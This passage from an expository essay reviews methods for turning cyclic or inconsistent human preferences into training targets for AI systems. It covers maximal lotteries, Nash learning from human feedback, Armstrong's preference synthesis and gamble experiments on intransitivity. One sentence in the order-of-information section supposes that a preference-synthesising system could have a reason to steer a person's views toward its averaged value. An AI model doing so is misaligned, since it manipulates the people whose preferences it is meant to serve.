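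Halpern and colleagues credit Kreweras with the idea of maximal lotteries and Fishburn with its systematic development. Others rediscovered it, and *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) lists "minimax winner" and "von Neumann winner" as other names for it. If one response beats every other, the lottery always picks it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulates five people ranking three options. Two rank them R, G, B and three rank them B, R, G. B beats each of the others by three votes to two, and a training method based on maximal lotteries converged on B. Reward-based training converged on R, which wins seven of its ten comparisons, while B wins six.

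Adding exact copies of an option can change Borda scores, but it doesn't change the other options' chances in the lottery. If C appears four times, the four copies share its 60%, and A and B keep 20% each. But if a near copy of C does as well as C against A and B and beats C itself with 51% of the votes, the lottery gives the near copy the whole 60% and the original nothing. That hardly matters if the two are interchangeable, but it means that tiny differences in the votes can decide which wording people see.

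### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to training language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response. This model can start as a language model that is asked which response is better, and then learn from human comparisons. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its prediction for a pair doesn't depend on which other pairs annotators compared, whereas the prediction of a fitted Bradley-Terry model does.

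The preference model then sets the payoffs in a game between two policies. Both respond to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Because the game is symmetric, the same policy can play both sides, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, this policy is the maximal lottery.

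As in ordinary training, Munos and colleagues penalise each policy for moving away from the starting model, and they prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe it with an equation equivalent to

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y\text{ over }\pi)/\tau\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty and $P(y\text{ over }\pi)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from the policy itself. The formula is the same as for reward-based training, except that this win probability replaces the fixed score. A response therefore loses value as the policy produces more of the responses that beat it.

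In the running example, with equal starting probabilities and $\tau=0.1$, the equilibrium is 39% A, 17% B and 44% C. As $\tau$ shrinks, the equilibrium approaches the maximal lottery.

The obvious way to reach the equilibrium is self-play, in which the policy trains against its current self. Without a penalty, this can go round in circles. A policy that mostly produces A learns to switch to C, then from C to B, and then from B back to A. The average of all the past policies does approach the equilibrium, but using it would mean storing many copies of a large model. Munos and colleagues instead have the policy play against a blend of itself and the starting model. They prove that the latest policy then approaches the penalised equilibrium, with a KL distance after $T$ rounds of at most

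$$\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

With $\tau=0.1$, it takes about 8,000 rounds to guarantee a distance below 0.1. The proof assumes exact preferences and a policy that can set every response's probability separately, which a neural network can't do.

In a test on text summaries, a separate language model judged 14 trained systems against one another. The system that beat all the others used a blend with one-eighth weight on the starting model, and it won 60% of its comparisons with a reward-trained system. A system trained only to beat the starting model won 15% of its comparisons with the reward-trained one. Munos and colleagues say the experiment wasn't meant to show that one approach is superior. The reward-trained system relied on a different learned model, and they hadn't tuned the methods closely.

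### The general preference model

A preference model that reads two responses together has two practical drawbacks. It must process every pair separately, so ranking 64 responses takes 2,016 evaluations instead of 64. Its prediction can also change if the responses swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a general preference model, which processes each response once and gives it a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version there are two numbers per response, and the log-odds that people prefer $i$ to $j$ are

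$$s(i,j)=a_i b_j-b_i a_j.$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so their order makes no difference. If $b$ is 1 for every response, the formula becomes $a_i-a_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Letting $b$ vary allows the formula to represent cycles. For example, giving A the numbers $(1,\,0)$, B $(0,\,1.386)$ and C $(-0.292,\,-0.405)$ reproduces all three percentages in the running example.

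Zhang and colleagues' full model uses several such pairs of numbers and adds up their contributions, learning to weight each pair according to the prompt. They prove that, with enough numbers per response, the model can match any set of pairwise log-odds.

They trained general preference models and Bradley-Terry models on the same roughly 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a model prefers the better of two responses. They also built datasets in which preferences between qualities form cycles, such as honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness and helpfulness over honesty. Finally, they used both kinds of model to train a chatbot and tested it on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4-turbo compared its answers with reference answers.

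| Test | Bradley-Terry | General preference model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2-billion-parameter model | 74.9% | 82.3% |
| RewardBench, 8-billion-parameter model | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Purpose-built cycles | 50.0–62.9% | 100% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 42.2% | 37.7% |

The RewardBench gain is large for the small model but slight for the larger one. For each model size, the general preference model's figure is the best RewardBench score among four versions, which differed in how many numbers they gave each response. The gain also isn't evidence of cycles, because RewardBench tests only pairs, and a model can do well on pairs without representing any cycle. The extra numbers may simply make the model easier to train.

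The perfect score on the purpose-built cycles shows that the model can represent cycles when the data are full of them. The test pairs were new, but they came from the training dataset. Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry model's results to guessing, but no set of scores can match more than two of the three preferences in a cycle. If the test consisted of complete cycles, the Bradley-Terry model could have scored at most about 67%, and three of its four results were above 61%.

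The two AlpacaEval rows come from the third round of training with the small preference model. In all 12 settings, the general preference model led to longer answers and a higher raw win rate, but in 10 of them it led to a lower length-adjusted win rate. Much of its apparent advantage may therefore reflect the AI judge's bias toward longer answers.

### Later games and a Markov chain

More recent papers try to make these methods more efficient or more stable. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* keeps Zhang and colleagues' model but generates new responses at every training step, treats each dimension of preference separately and controls how far the policy drifts. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) also starts from that model and proposes an explicit decomposition of preferences. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the game to image generators and adds a penalty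 that keeps each update close to the last.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged. It samples $N$ responses to a prompt, uses the preference model to compare them in pairs, and calculates an equilibrium over the sample. The number of queries grows as $N^2$, so the method suits a few important questions better than millions of routine ones.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, drop the opponent altogether. They consider Nash learning pessimistic, because it prepares for the rival that would do most damage. In their method, the system starts with a response and repeatedly replaces it with another, favouring replacements that people prefer to the current response. The probability of moving from $x$ to $y$ is proportional to

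$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(v(y,x)\big).$$

Using log-odds for $v$ and equal starting probabilities, we can follow the running example.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After one step | 43% | 25% | 33% |
| After two steps | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| In the long run | 39% | 25% | 36% |

Koriyama and Liang prove that when the cyclic part of the preferences is small, the first step is close to training on a reward equal to each response's average strength of preference. In the example, those averages are the least-squares scores from HodgeRank, and a policy trained on them would produce 45% A, 23% B and 32% C. The cyclic part begins to affect the result at the second step, which captures most of its effect. Two rounds of training might therefore be enough, although the theorem doesn't cover a cycle as strong as the one in the example.

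The result depends on the scale of $v$. If we multiply the log-odds by ten, the chain almost always moves from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, so it spends about a third of its time on each. Its moves then depend on the direction of the majorities but not on their size.

### Random answers to one question

A maximal lottery can give two people different answers to the same question purely by chance. Its guarantee applies to the average over many draws, so it offers little to someone who asks once. In the running example, whichever answer that person gets, most annotators would prefer one of the others.

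Defenders can reply that language models usually choose their words partly at random, and that the lottery adds randomness only when no response beats all the others. Always giving the same response would also overrule a majority of at least 60%. These arguments are good for questions such as which poem to write, but weaker for medical advice, where people may reasonably expect the same answer as other patients. A developer could draw once and give everyone that response, but the system would then be as predictable and as easy to beat as one that always chose A.

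### Training cost and instability

A penalty for moving away from the starting model stops the policy from cycling, but it also changes the result. With $\tau=0.1$, A's share in the example is 39%, nearly double its share in the maximal lottery. A smaller penalty brings the result closer to the lottery but weakens the guarantee, because the number of rounds needed grows with $1/\tau^2$.

More training doesn't always help. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the average answer grew from 2,115 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) in the second round to 3,249 in the third, and the length-adjusted win rate fell from 40.8% to 39.0%. The Bradley-Terry version also got slightly worse in that round, so the game isn't the only possible cause.

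### Fitting noise

Ten responses have nine independent gaps between their scores, but 45 pairwise strengths. A pairwise model can therefore represent real cycles, but it can also turn sampling errors into false ones. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to C. C will still win a ten-person vote about one time in six. If that happens after A has beaten B and B has beaten C, a Bradley-Terry fit can correct the error using the other two results. A model that treats each pair separately will instead contain a cycle, and the lottery will often select C.

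Real preference models don't treat each pair separately, since they learn from features of many responses, and the added flexibility of Zhang and colleagues' model didn't worsen its overall performance on RewardBench. But typical training data contain no complete loops, so any cycle the model predicts is a guess about comparisons that nobody made. To test these guesses, a developer could collect votes on all three pairs in many sets of three responses, train on two pairs from each set and predict the third. If the cycles are real, the pairwise model should predict the third pair better than a model that gives each response a single score.

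### Poor representation of minorities

Munos and colleagues argue that Nash learning reflects a diverse population better than scores do. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that combine into a cycle. Maximising the scores selects only one response, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes can switch it to another. The Nash equilibrium selects each response about a third of the time, and these proportions change smoothly with the groups' sizes.

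That smoothness depends on the cycle. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two responses, the first of which is preferred by slightly more than half of the population. Without a penalty, reward-based training and Nash learning both produce the first response every time, and if a few people change their minds, both switch entirely to the second. Even with a cycle, a response's share of the lottery needn't match its support. In the running example, 40% of annotators rank A first, but the lottery gives A a probability of only 20%.

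Kim and colleagues also point out that a response's share can fall when it gains support. Suppose 10% of the annotators in the running example had ranked the responses B, A, C instead of A, B, C. A would have beaten B with 70% of the votes instead of 80%, and the lottery would have given A 25%. When those annotators move A to first place, its share falls to 20%.

Kim and colleagues would prefer each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise votes usually don't determine those shares, so they work out which populations could have produced the votes and choose a policy that gives every group at least some representation. In the running example, the votes do determine the shares, and full proportionality would give A 40%, B 20% and C 40%.

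Horwitz and colleagues raise a related concern. Nash learning maximises an average win rate, and a response that everyone finds acceptable can have the same average as one that some people love and others find harmful. They replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, and prove that self-play with a single policy still finds the equilibrium. They report better safety results with no statistically significant drop in the overall win rate.

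Halpern and colleagues report that the lottery has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility among rules that see only anonymous votes. A defender of majority rule can answer that proportional representation suits some questions better than others. If 51% of annotators like blunt answers and 49% like gentle ones, using each style about half the time respects both groups. But if 49% wrongly believe that a dose of medicine is safe, a proportional system would recommend that dose almost half the time.

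## The view that a consistent utility has to be constructed, not discovered

The three views so far assume that a person's preferences exist before anyone asks about them. A fourth view is that people often haven't settled what they want, so there is no complete set of preferences to find. If an AI system needs a utility function, its developers have to build one from the partial preferences a person does have.

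In 2019, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the theorem that behaviour alone doesn't determine preferences, published a research agenda for constructing a consistent utility function. He explained it in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). Armstrong describes human preferences as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and thinks the last problem is the hardest. For example, someone may believe in resisting tyrants and also in removing bad leaders through elections. If an elected leader starts ruling like a dictator, the two beliefs support different responses, and the person may never have considered such a case.

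### Partial preferences

Because behaviour isn't enough, Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models. Someone deciding whether to invite a friend to the cinema imagines seeing the film with and without the friend, and judges one better. Armstrong calls this a partial preference, since it covers a tiny part of the world and leaves out most of what the person cares about. Counting these judgements as what the person wants is still a normative assumption, but the theorem, which concerns only behaviour, doesn't rule it out.

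Armstrong proposes eliciting partial preferences with "one-step hypotheticals", brief descriptions of an imagined situation. They need to be brief because a long description could create the preference it was meant to reveal. Even a short question can require most people to reason through several preferences. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, given a 10% chance that they all die.

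People also have preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. Armstrong calls these meta-preferences. His procedure groups similar partial preferences, extends them to new situations, puts them on a common scale, weights them by strength and adds them up. Meta-preferences can change the weights, and some can change the procedure itself. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes this as working from the top level down and updating the procedure after each level.

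Armstrong describes his procedure as synthesising a utility function rather than learning one because he doesn't think there is a correct answer for it to approach. A developer training a system to play a game can check whether it wins. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong points out that preference synthesis has no such test, since anyone who could state the right result would already have solved the problem. He therefore aims for an "adequate" result, one that reflects the person's strong preferences and avoids disasters.

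He wants the result to be a utility function mainly because he expects it to be stable. Without one, he argues, a person's choices depend on the order in which they encounter their options, and their preferences may drift.

### A wish to eat, a wish to be thin and a wish not to care

Suppose someone likes cake, wants to be thin, and wishes they didn't care about their weight. Armstrong's earlier post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018) discusses a similar conflict over bacon. It treats the wish not to care only as a reason to give thinness less influence, whereas a wish to be fat would be a reason to gain weight.

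The post's rule, with a common scale added, is

$$U=\sum_R \max\Big(0,\ \sum_v W(v)\,E(v,R)\Big)\,\hat R,$$

where $\hat R$ is a goal such as thinness after rescaling, $W(v)$ is how strongly the person holds a wish $v$, and $E(v,R)$ is how far that wish supports the goal (positive) or rejects it (negative). The maximum stops a rejected goal from turning into its opposite.

A person's wish for cake has a strength of 9, their wish to be thin 8 and their wish not to care about being thin 3. Each wish fully supports or rejects its goal, so eating cake keeps a weight of 9 and thinness falls to $8-3=5$. If the wish not to care had a strength of 10, it would only reduce the weight of thinness to zero, whereas a wish to be fat with a strength of 10 would instead leave a net weight of 2 in favour of getting fatter.

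The person can eat no cake, cake at weekends or cake every day. We need to put the two goals on a common scale before adding them up. Min-max normalisation gives a score of 1 to the best option and 0 to the worst. Mean-max normalisation gives 1 to the best option and sets the average score to 0.

| Option | Enjoyment | Thinness | Min-max total | Mean-max total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cake | 0 | 10 | 5.0 | −4.0 |
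| Weekends | 5 | 8 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Every day | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 1.5 |

Min-max recommends cake every day, and mean-max recommends cake only on weekends. Enjoyment and thinness both range over ten points, so min-max counts a point of each equally before applying the weights. Mean-max divides enjoyment by 5 and thinness by 4, the distances from their averages to their best values, which makes a point of thinness count 25% more before weighting. Without the wish not to care about thinness, its weight would have stayed at 8 and both methods would have chosen weekends.

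In the 2019 interview, Armstrong said he was using mean-max, but that several methods seemed acceptable and he had found none with all the properties he wanted. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* favours mean-max because it gives each utility function an equal chance to move the outcome away from what a random policy would produce, though it acknowledges that "random policy" isn't well defined.

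In the example, suppose the person could also eat pie every day, with the same enjoyment and the same effect on their weight as daily cake. The new option raises the average enjoyment to 6.25 and lowers the average thinness to 4.5. The mean-max totals become 0.2 for weekends and 4.9 for either daily option, so the recommendation changes. The min-max totals remain 8.5 and 9.0. Mean-max is therefore as sensitive to duplicates as the Borda score.

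Armstrong later found a problem with normalising and adding even when the scale is not in dispute. In *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, he gives a set of equally strong partial preferences for which the method assigns A and B the same utility, although the only direct comparison between them favours A.

### Preferences as a vector field

Another proposal represents preferences as arrows on a map instead of a list of wishes. Suppose someone is choosing a car by its sportiness and weight. Each possible car is a point on the map, and the arrow there shows which small change the person would like most and how strongly. If the arrows all point uphill on a single landscape, the landscape's height is a utility function. If the arrows circulate, the person can approve of every change in a series and end up with the car they started with.

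For example, let $x$ and $y$ be a car's distance from some central car in sportiness and weight, and let the arrows be

$$F(x,y)=(-x-y,\;x-y)=\underbrace{(-x,-y)}_{\text{slope}}+\underbrace{(-y,x)}_{\text{circulation}}.$$

The arrows spiral inwards and can be split into two parts. The first part points straight at the centre and is the slope of $-\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$. The second goes round in circles, so one anticlockwise trip around a circle of radius 1 gives an apparent gain of $2\pi$ even though it ends at the same car. The proposal is to drop the second part and use $-\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$ as the utility function. This is the continuous counterpart of the HodgeRank calculation. If some combinations of features are impossible, the map has a hole, and arrows can circulate around it even if they don't circulate around any small loop elsewhere.

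The resulting utility has a clear peak at the central car and contains no trace of the part that was dropped, although that part was as strong as the one kept at every point. One critic objected in the comments that this discards valuable information, because a contradiction may be a sign that the person doesn't know or that a group hasn't agreed, whereas a consistent utility function gives a definite answer to every question. If the function is slightly wrong, a powerful system that maximises it may produce a terrible outcome. The critic preferred a "humble" system that makes changes nobody opposes and mostly leaves contested choices to people.

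Other commenters replied that a consistent ordering can put any acceptable outcome at the top, including one in which people keep the power to decide. They added that a humble system needs weights too. If it finds $100, it can give the money to Alice or to Bob without harming anyone, but it still has to choose between them.

These replies show that consistency and caution are compatible, but removing the circulation doesn't by itself make a system cautious. A developer who takes the objection seriously could keep the circulating part as a record of where the utility is least reliable, and have the system ask before acting in those cases.

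### When meta-preferences conflict

Armstrong uses meta-preferences to settle conflicts between ordinary preferences, but meta-preferences conflict too. Someone may want long-term aims to override impulses and also want to stop policing themselves. Armstrong's first answer is to weight and combine meta-preferences in the same way as other preferences. That works if each meta-preference refers only to preferences at a lower level, but the two in this example reject each other.

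For such loops, *Resolving human values* puts the wishes in an order and adjusts each wish's strength by the support or rejection it gets from the wishes before it, without letting the strength fall below zero. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. Suppose the wish for discipline has a strength of 3, the wish to stop policing has a strength of 2, and each fully rejects the other.

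| Order | Discipline | No policing |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline first | 3 | 0 |
| No policing first | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

When conflicting wishes are applied in order, the first one determines the result. Averaging them avoids having to choose an order and always gives an answer, but the person might not recognise a two-to-one compromise as their view. Armstrong doesn't claim a deep justification for averaging.

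He concedes that the method can't handle one common meta-preference. Many people would reject any account of their values simply because a machine produced it. He compares this to a Gödel sentence, a self-referential statement that defeats the system it belongs to, and lists the problem among his biggest worries.

### When the order of information matters

The order in which people learn things also affects what they come to want. *Resolving human values* gives the example of someone who has never thought about liposuction. They will oppose it if they first hear that lazy people use it to cheat, and accept it if they first hear that efficient people use it to optimise. Armstrong proposes averaging over the possible futures in which the person forms a view without undue influence from the AI. He calls the definition of those futures vitally important and admits that he hasn't settled it.

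The average can also differ from every view the person might come to hold. If they object to liposuction with a strength of 6 in half of these futures and 0 in the other half, the system will use 3, and the person will disagree with it either way. If they also want the system to agree with them, the system has a reason to steer their views towards 3.

### How much the designer decides

The cake example already involved a designer's choices about scale, averaging and the list of options. Armstrong accepts that any method must make many such choices and tries to write them down so that others can criticise them. He treats them as defaults, which a person's strong meta-preferences can override. The override helps only people who have such meta-preferences, and few people have thought about how to normalise a utility function.

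His main defence is that the details shouldn't matter much. A future designed by someone who gives equal weight to total and average happiness might look very different from one designed with a 45–55 split, but he thinks someone who is roughly undecided should find both acceptable. If small changes to the procedure could lead to disaster, he says, the whole approach has failed.

The cake example fits this defence because neither recommendation is a disaster. The defence is weaker in unfamiliar situations, where a person's existing preferences may not be enough to tell a good outcome from a bad one. Armstrong's example is a race of beings bred to want slavery without enjoying it. He responds that an AI should avoid futures in which our moral categories break down, though he doesn't object to radical change that leaves those categories intact.

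Armstrong thinks it would be riskier for the designer to hand these decisions back by letting the person reflect until their preferences no longer conflict. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate, and whose improved self wants the same. After enough rounds, he values insects as much as people, then rocks as much as people, and finally removes people to protect the mountains. The first self would be horrified by the last, even though each self approves of the next. Armstrong therefore wants the synthesis to stay close to the person's original preferences, even if the result is less elegant.

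### A toy robot and later work

*Full toy model for preference learning* (Armstrong, 2019) applies the procedure to an invented robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt into bins. The strength of the robot's preferences varies with how someone words the question. It dislikes seeing eggs move along the belt but has no preference between an egg on the belt and one on the floor. The procedure fills this gap by giving the two categories the same average value, so some positions on the belt get a positive value that nothing in the robot's preferences supports. Armstrong calls these values "very odd" and removes them with a meta-preference that only the bins should matter. When purple objects arrive, he finds three reasonable ways to extend the robot's preferences, and choosing between them requires a further default or meta-preference.

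The test covers how to combine preferences but not how to find them, which Armstrong considers the more important half of the project. He wrote the robot's preferences himself and assumed that machine learning would identify which differences in wording were irrelevant. In the 2019 interview, he gave the agenda a 10% chance of leading to aligned AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas useful to other methods.

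Armstrong has since concentrated on underdefined preferences. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he discusses what to do when the concepts behind a goal stop applying, much as physicists had to carry old results into a new framework after they gave up the ether. He says the aim is for an AI to construct reasonable extensions of human values.

In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the pseudonymous writer niplav provides working but very slow code that changes a set of preferences as little as possible to make it consistent. In a related summary, niplav (2023) compares two methods on seven criteria and finds that two of the criteria are incompatible. The algorithm often has several equally good answers. In the running example, the majorities for B over C and for C over A are tied for smallest, so even with a rule that reversed only the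 smallest majority, someone would still have to choose between the orders A, B, C and C, A, B.

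## Whether people's cyclic choices are noise: the experiments

If a person's cycles are errors around a real utility, they should fade when the person judges the same options many times, whereas a cycle that reflects the person's actual preferences should recur. Psychologists and economists have tested this mostly with gambles, because a gamble has only two attributes, the prize and the chance of winning it, and researchers can set both exactly.

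### Tversky's five gambles

Tversky's 1969 experiment used five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Participants saw the chances as slices of a wheel, on which 7/24 and 8/24 look almost the same. Tversky expected some people to ignore such a small difference and take the larger prize, but to notice the larger difference between a and e and take the better chance. These people would choose a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e, but e over a. This is the flat-hunter's rule, with chance and prize in place of price and size.

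*Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) describes how Tversky selected and tested his participants. Eighteen students first compared the neighbouring gambles and the extreme pair, a and e, three times each. Tversky kept the eight who mostly took the larger prize between neighbours and the better chance between a and e. They then compared all ten pairs 20 times each over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

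Nobody chose the same way every time, so Tversky treated whichever gamble a person chose more often as the one they preferred. He then tested a condition called weak stochastic transitivity:

$$\text{if } P(A\text{ over }B)\ge\tfrac12 \text{ and } P(B\text{ over }C)\ge\tfrac12, \text{ then } P(A\text{ over }C)\ge\tfrac12.$$

He reported that five of the eight significantly violated it.

### Why a majority cycle doesn't prove a cyclic preference

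Someone with one fixed utility function, whose errors are equally likely to favour either option, satisfies weak stochastic transitivity because they choose the better option at least half the time. A violation is therefore evidence against that simple version of the error view. But Jim's adviser also violates the condition, even though she follows some ranking each day.

Chance can also produce majority cycles. Five gambles make ten pairs, so the majority choices can form $2^{10}=1{,}024$ patterns, only 120 of which are rankings. Ignoring ties, someone who tossed a coin for every choice would show at least one majority cycle about 88% of the time.

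A significance test should allow for this, but Tversky's used the wrong reference distribution. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, so when the data violate it, the best-fitting transitive probabilities lie on the edge of the permitted region, where the usual chi-square distribution doesn't apply. Iverson and Falmagne worked out the right distribution in 1985 and found a significant violation for only one of the eight participants. The correction had little effect on the field. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over the following decades and fewer than 25 of the correction.

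### A test that allows rankings to change

Regenwetter and colleagues instead tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequality. Anyone who follows some ranking on each occasion must satisfy it, even if the ranking changes. Six of the eight participants had choice percentages that violated the inequality, but only one participant's clearly did so by more than chance would explain ($p=0.01$), and another's were borderline ($p=0.05$). Tversky had picked these eight from 18 people because they seemed likely to choose in cycles, and 18 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average.

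They then ran a new experiment with 18 students, none of them preselected. The students compared every pair of gambles within three sets of five, 20 times each. One set used Tversky's prizes, updated to 2007 dollars. In another, all the gambles had the same expected value, $8.80, which made the trade-off harder. In the third, the prizes were goods such as coffees, sandwiches and film rentals. Between repetitions of a pair, the students judged many other gambles, so that they would be less likely to remember their earlier answers.

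That gave 54 sets of choices. Only two violated the triangle inequality significantly, about as many as chance would produce. To check that the test could detect violations, the researchers simulated 1,000 people whose choice probabilities broke the inequality, and the test detected 77% of them. They concluded that there is little evidence that people have intransitive preferences. In the data they reanalysed from earlier studies, the evidence of intransitivity was stronger for birds, with 4 of 12 showing significant violations.

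Both violations in the new experiment came from one student, participant 16, in the two sets with cash prizes, and both had $p<0.01$. If the results from the two sets were independent, the chance that any of the 18 students would show two such violations by luck is less than 1 in 500. The experiment therefore suggests that cyclic preferences are uncommon, but it doesn't rule out that some people have them.

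### Cycles that the triangle inequality misses

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects that reporting percentages for each pair separately discards the most useful evidence, which is which of a person's choices occur together. He imagines two people who compare A, B and C in 100 rounds, judging every pair once per round.

| | Person with changing rankings | Person with cycles |
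|---|---|---|
| Rounds with ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Rounds with ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Rounds with ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Rounds with cycle A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Rounds with the reverse cycle | 0 | 34 |
| Chose A over B | 66% | 66% |
| Chose B over C | 67% | 66% |
| Chose C over A | 67% | 66% |

The two people's percentages are almost identical and both satisfy the triangle inequality, even though one person is transitive in every round and the other in none. The simulation that checked the test's power couldn't reveal this weakness because it included only people whose percentages broke the inequality. Nobody kept Tversky's data in a form that would show which of the two his participants resembled.

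The triangle inequality can also fail for someone with a fixed ranking. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of a person who always ranks A above B and B above C, but chooses wrongly 5% of the time between A and B, 5% between B and C, and 25% between A and C. This person chooses A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% of the time, and C over A 25% of the time. These percentages add up to 215%, which is over the limit of 200%.

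The test by Regenwetter and colleagues also assumes that each choice is an independent draw from the person's mixture of rankings. Birnbaum checked this assumption in their data by comparing each student's rounds with one another. For 15 of the 18 students, rounds closer together in time were more alike, which would be very unlikely if the draws were independent ($p=0.004$). The students' preferences seem to have drifted during the experiment, as they might if people learn what they like while they choose.

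### Estimating a separate error rate for each pair

Birnbaum prefers what he calls a true-and-error model. It assumes that a person has one set of true preferences during a round, which may be cyclic, and makes independent mistakes. Each pair has its own error rate, which the researcher estimates by asking about the pair twice in the same round. If the error rate is $e$, the person gives two different answers with probability

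$$2e(1-e),$$

because exactly one of the answers must be a mistake. An 18% reversal rate therefore implies a 10% error rate.

Birnbaum applied the model to an earlier experiment in which 327 people judged gambles like Tversky's, but with prizes 100 times larger. On one pair of neighbouring gambles, 71 people reversed their choice, which implies an error rate of about 12%. On a pair three steps apart, 24 people did, which implies a rate of about 4%. These estimates fit the idea that people make more mistakes when the options are close. For one set of three gambles, the estimated share of people with truly cyclic preferences was about 1%.

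Birnbaum agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that the evidence for Tversky's cycle is weak, but he suspects that a few cases are real. He points to participant 4 in their experiment, who passed the triangle test ($p=0.09$). In 12 of 20 rounds, this student chose the larger prize in all three comparisons of neighbouring gambles in a chain of four, but the better chance of winning when comparing the two ends of the chain. Under independence and transitivity, this cycle would appear in a given round with probability at most 32%, and in 12 or more of 20 rounds less than 1% of the time. But four gambles can be chosen from the five in five ways, so a striking result in one of these sets is less surprising.

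The same model found far more cycles in an experiment with other gambles. David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna had asked 100 people to compare 11 sets of three gambles, with each pair shown twice. In one set the options were:

- X: equal chances of £15, £15 and £3
- Y: £10 for certain
- Z: equal chances of £27, £5 and £5

Butler and Pogrebna expected people to choose whichever gamble was more likely to pay more than the other. X beats Y two times in three, Y beats Z two times in three, and Z beats X five times in nine, so this rule leads to a cycle. Birnbaum (2020) reports in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* that nobody made those three choices on both occasions, but 26 people chose the opposite cycle both times, taking Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z.

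Birnbaum estimates that 51% of the participants truly had this opposite cycle for these gambles, and 34% and 38% had it for two other sets. The average over all 11 sets was 18%. The 51% is the least reliable of these figures because the model fitted that set badly. The participants had also ranked the three gambles between the two rounds, which may have changed some preferences. Even so, it is hard to explain by carelessness why 26 people out of 100 repeated one particular cycle. The same method gave about 1% for Tversky's gambles, so the rate depends heavily on which gambles are used.

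### Fitting a model to each person

Ranyard and colleagues return to Tversky's gambles and ask which rule best describes each person. In their model, people compare the difference in prizes with the difference in chances. The log-odds of choosing the larger prize are

$$a_0+a_1 d,$$

where $d$ is the number of steps between the two gambles, from 1 to 4. If this changes sign between 1 and 4, the person favours one attribute for small differences and the other for large ones, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. For example, $a_0=1.2$ and $a_1=-0.5$ give these choices:

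| Steps apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the larger prize | 67% | 55% | 43% | 31% |

This person usually chooses a over c and c over e, but e over a.

Across seven datasets, including Tversky's, a model of this kind that predicts majority cycles best fit about a third of the participants. In the studies that reported results for every participant, about a quarter were best described by a constant tendency to choose the larger prize or the better chance, and most of these nearly always chose by one attribute.

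One third of participants is an upper estimate, because Ranyard and colleagues class a third of those cases as inconclusive. The example above is inconclusive because its percentages satisfy every triangle inequality ($0.55+0.55-0.31=0.79$ for a, c and e), so a mixture of rankings would produce the same data. Without such cases, the share is a little over a fifth.

The methods even give different results for individuals. Among the 18 students tested on the updated version of Tversky's gambles, the triangle test picks out participant 16. Ranyard and colleagues find four students whose choices fit a cyclic rule, but another team's analysis found strong evidence against transitivity for only one of those four, participant 4.

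Researchers also dispute what produces Tversky's pattern. Birnbaum suggests that people may see two nearly equal slices of a wheel as identical and so treat the chances as equal. The cycle would then come from misperception rather than from what people want. But Ranyard and colleagues cite a 1977 experiment in which some participants still had majority cycles when they read the chances as numbers, so misperceiving the wheel is unlikely to explain all the cycles.

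### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues try to separate preferences from noise by measuring how long people take to choose. People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Mistakes are more common when people like the options almost equally, so a cycle caused by mistakes should typically include at least one slow choice.

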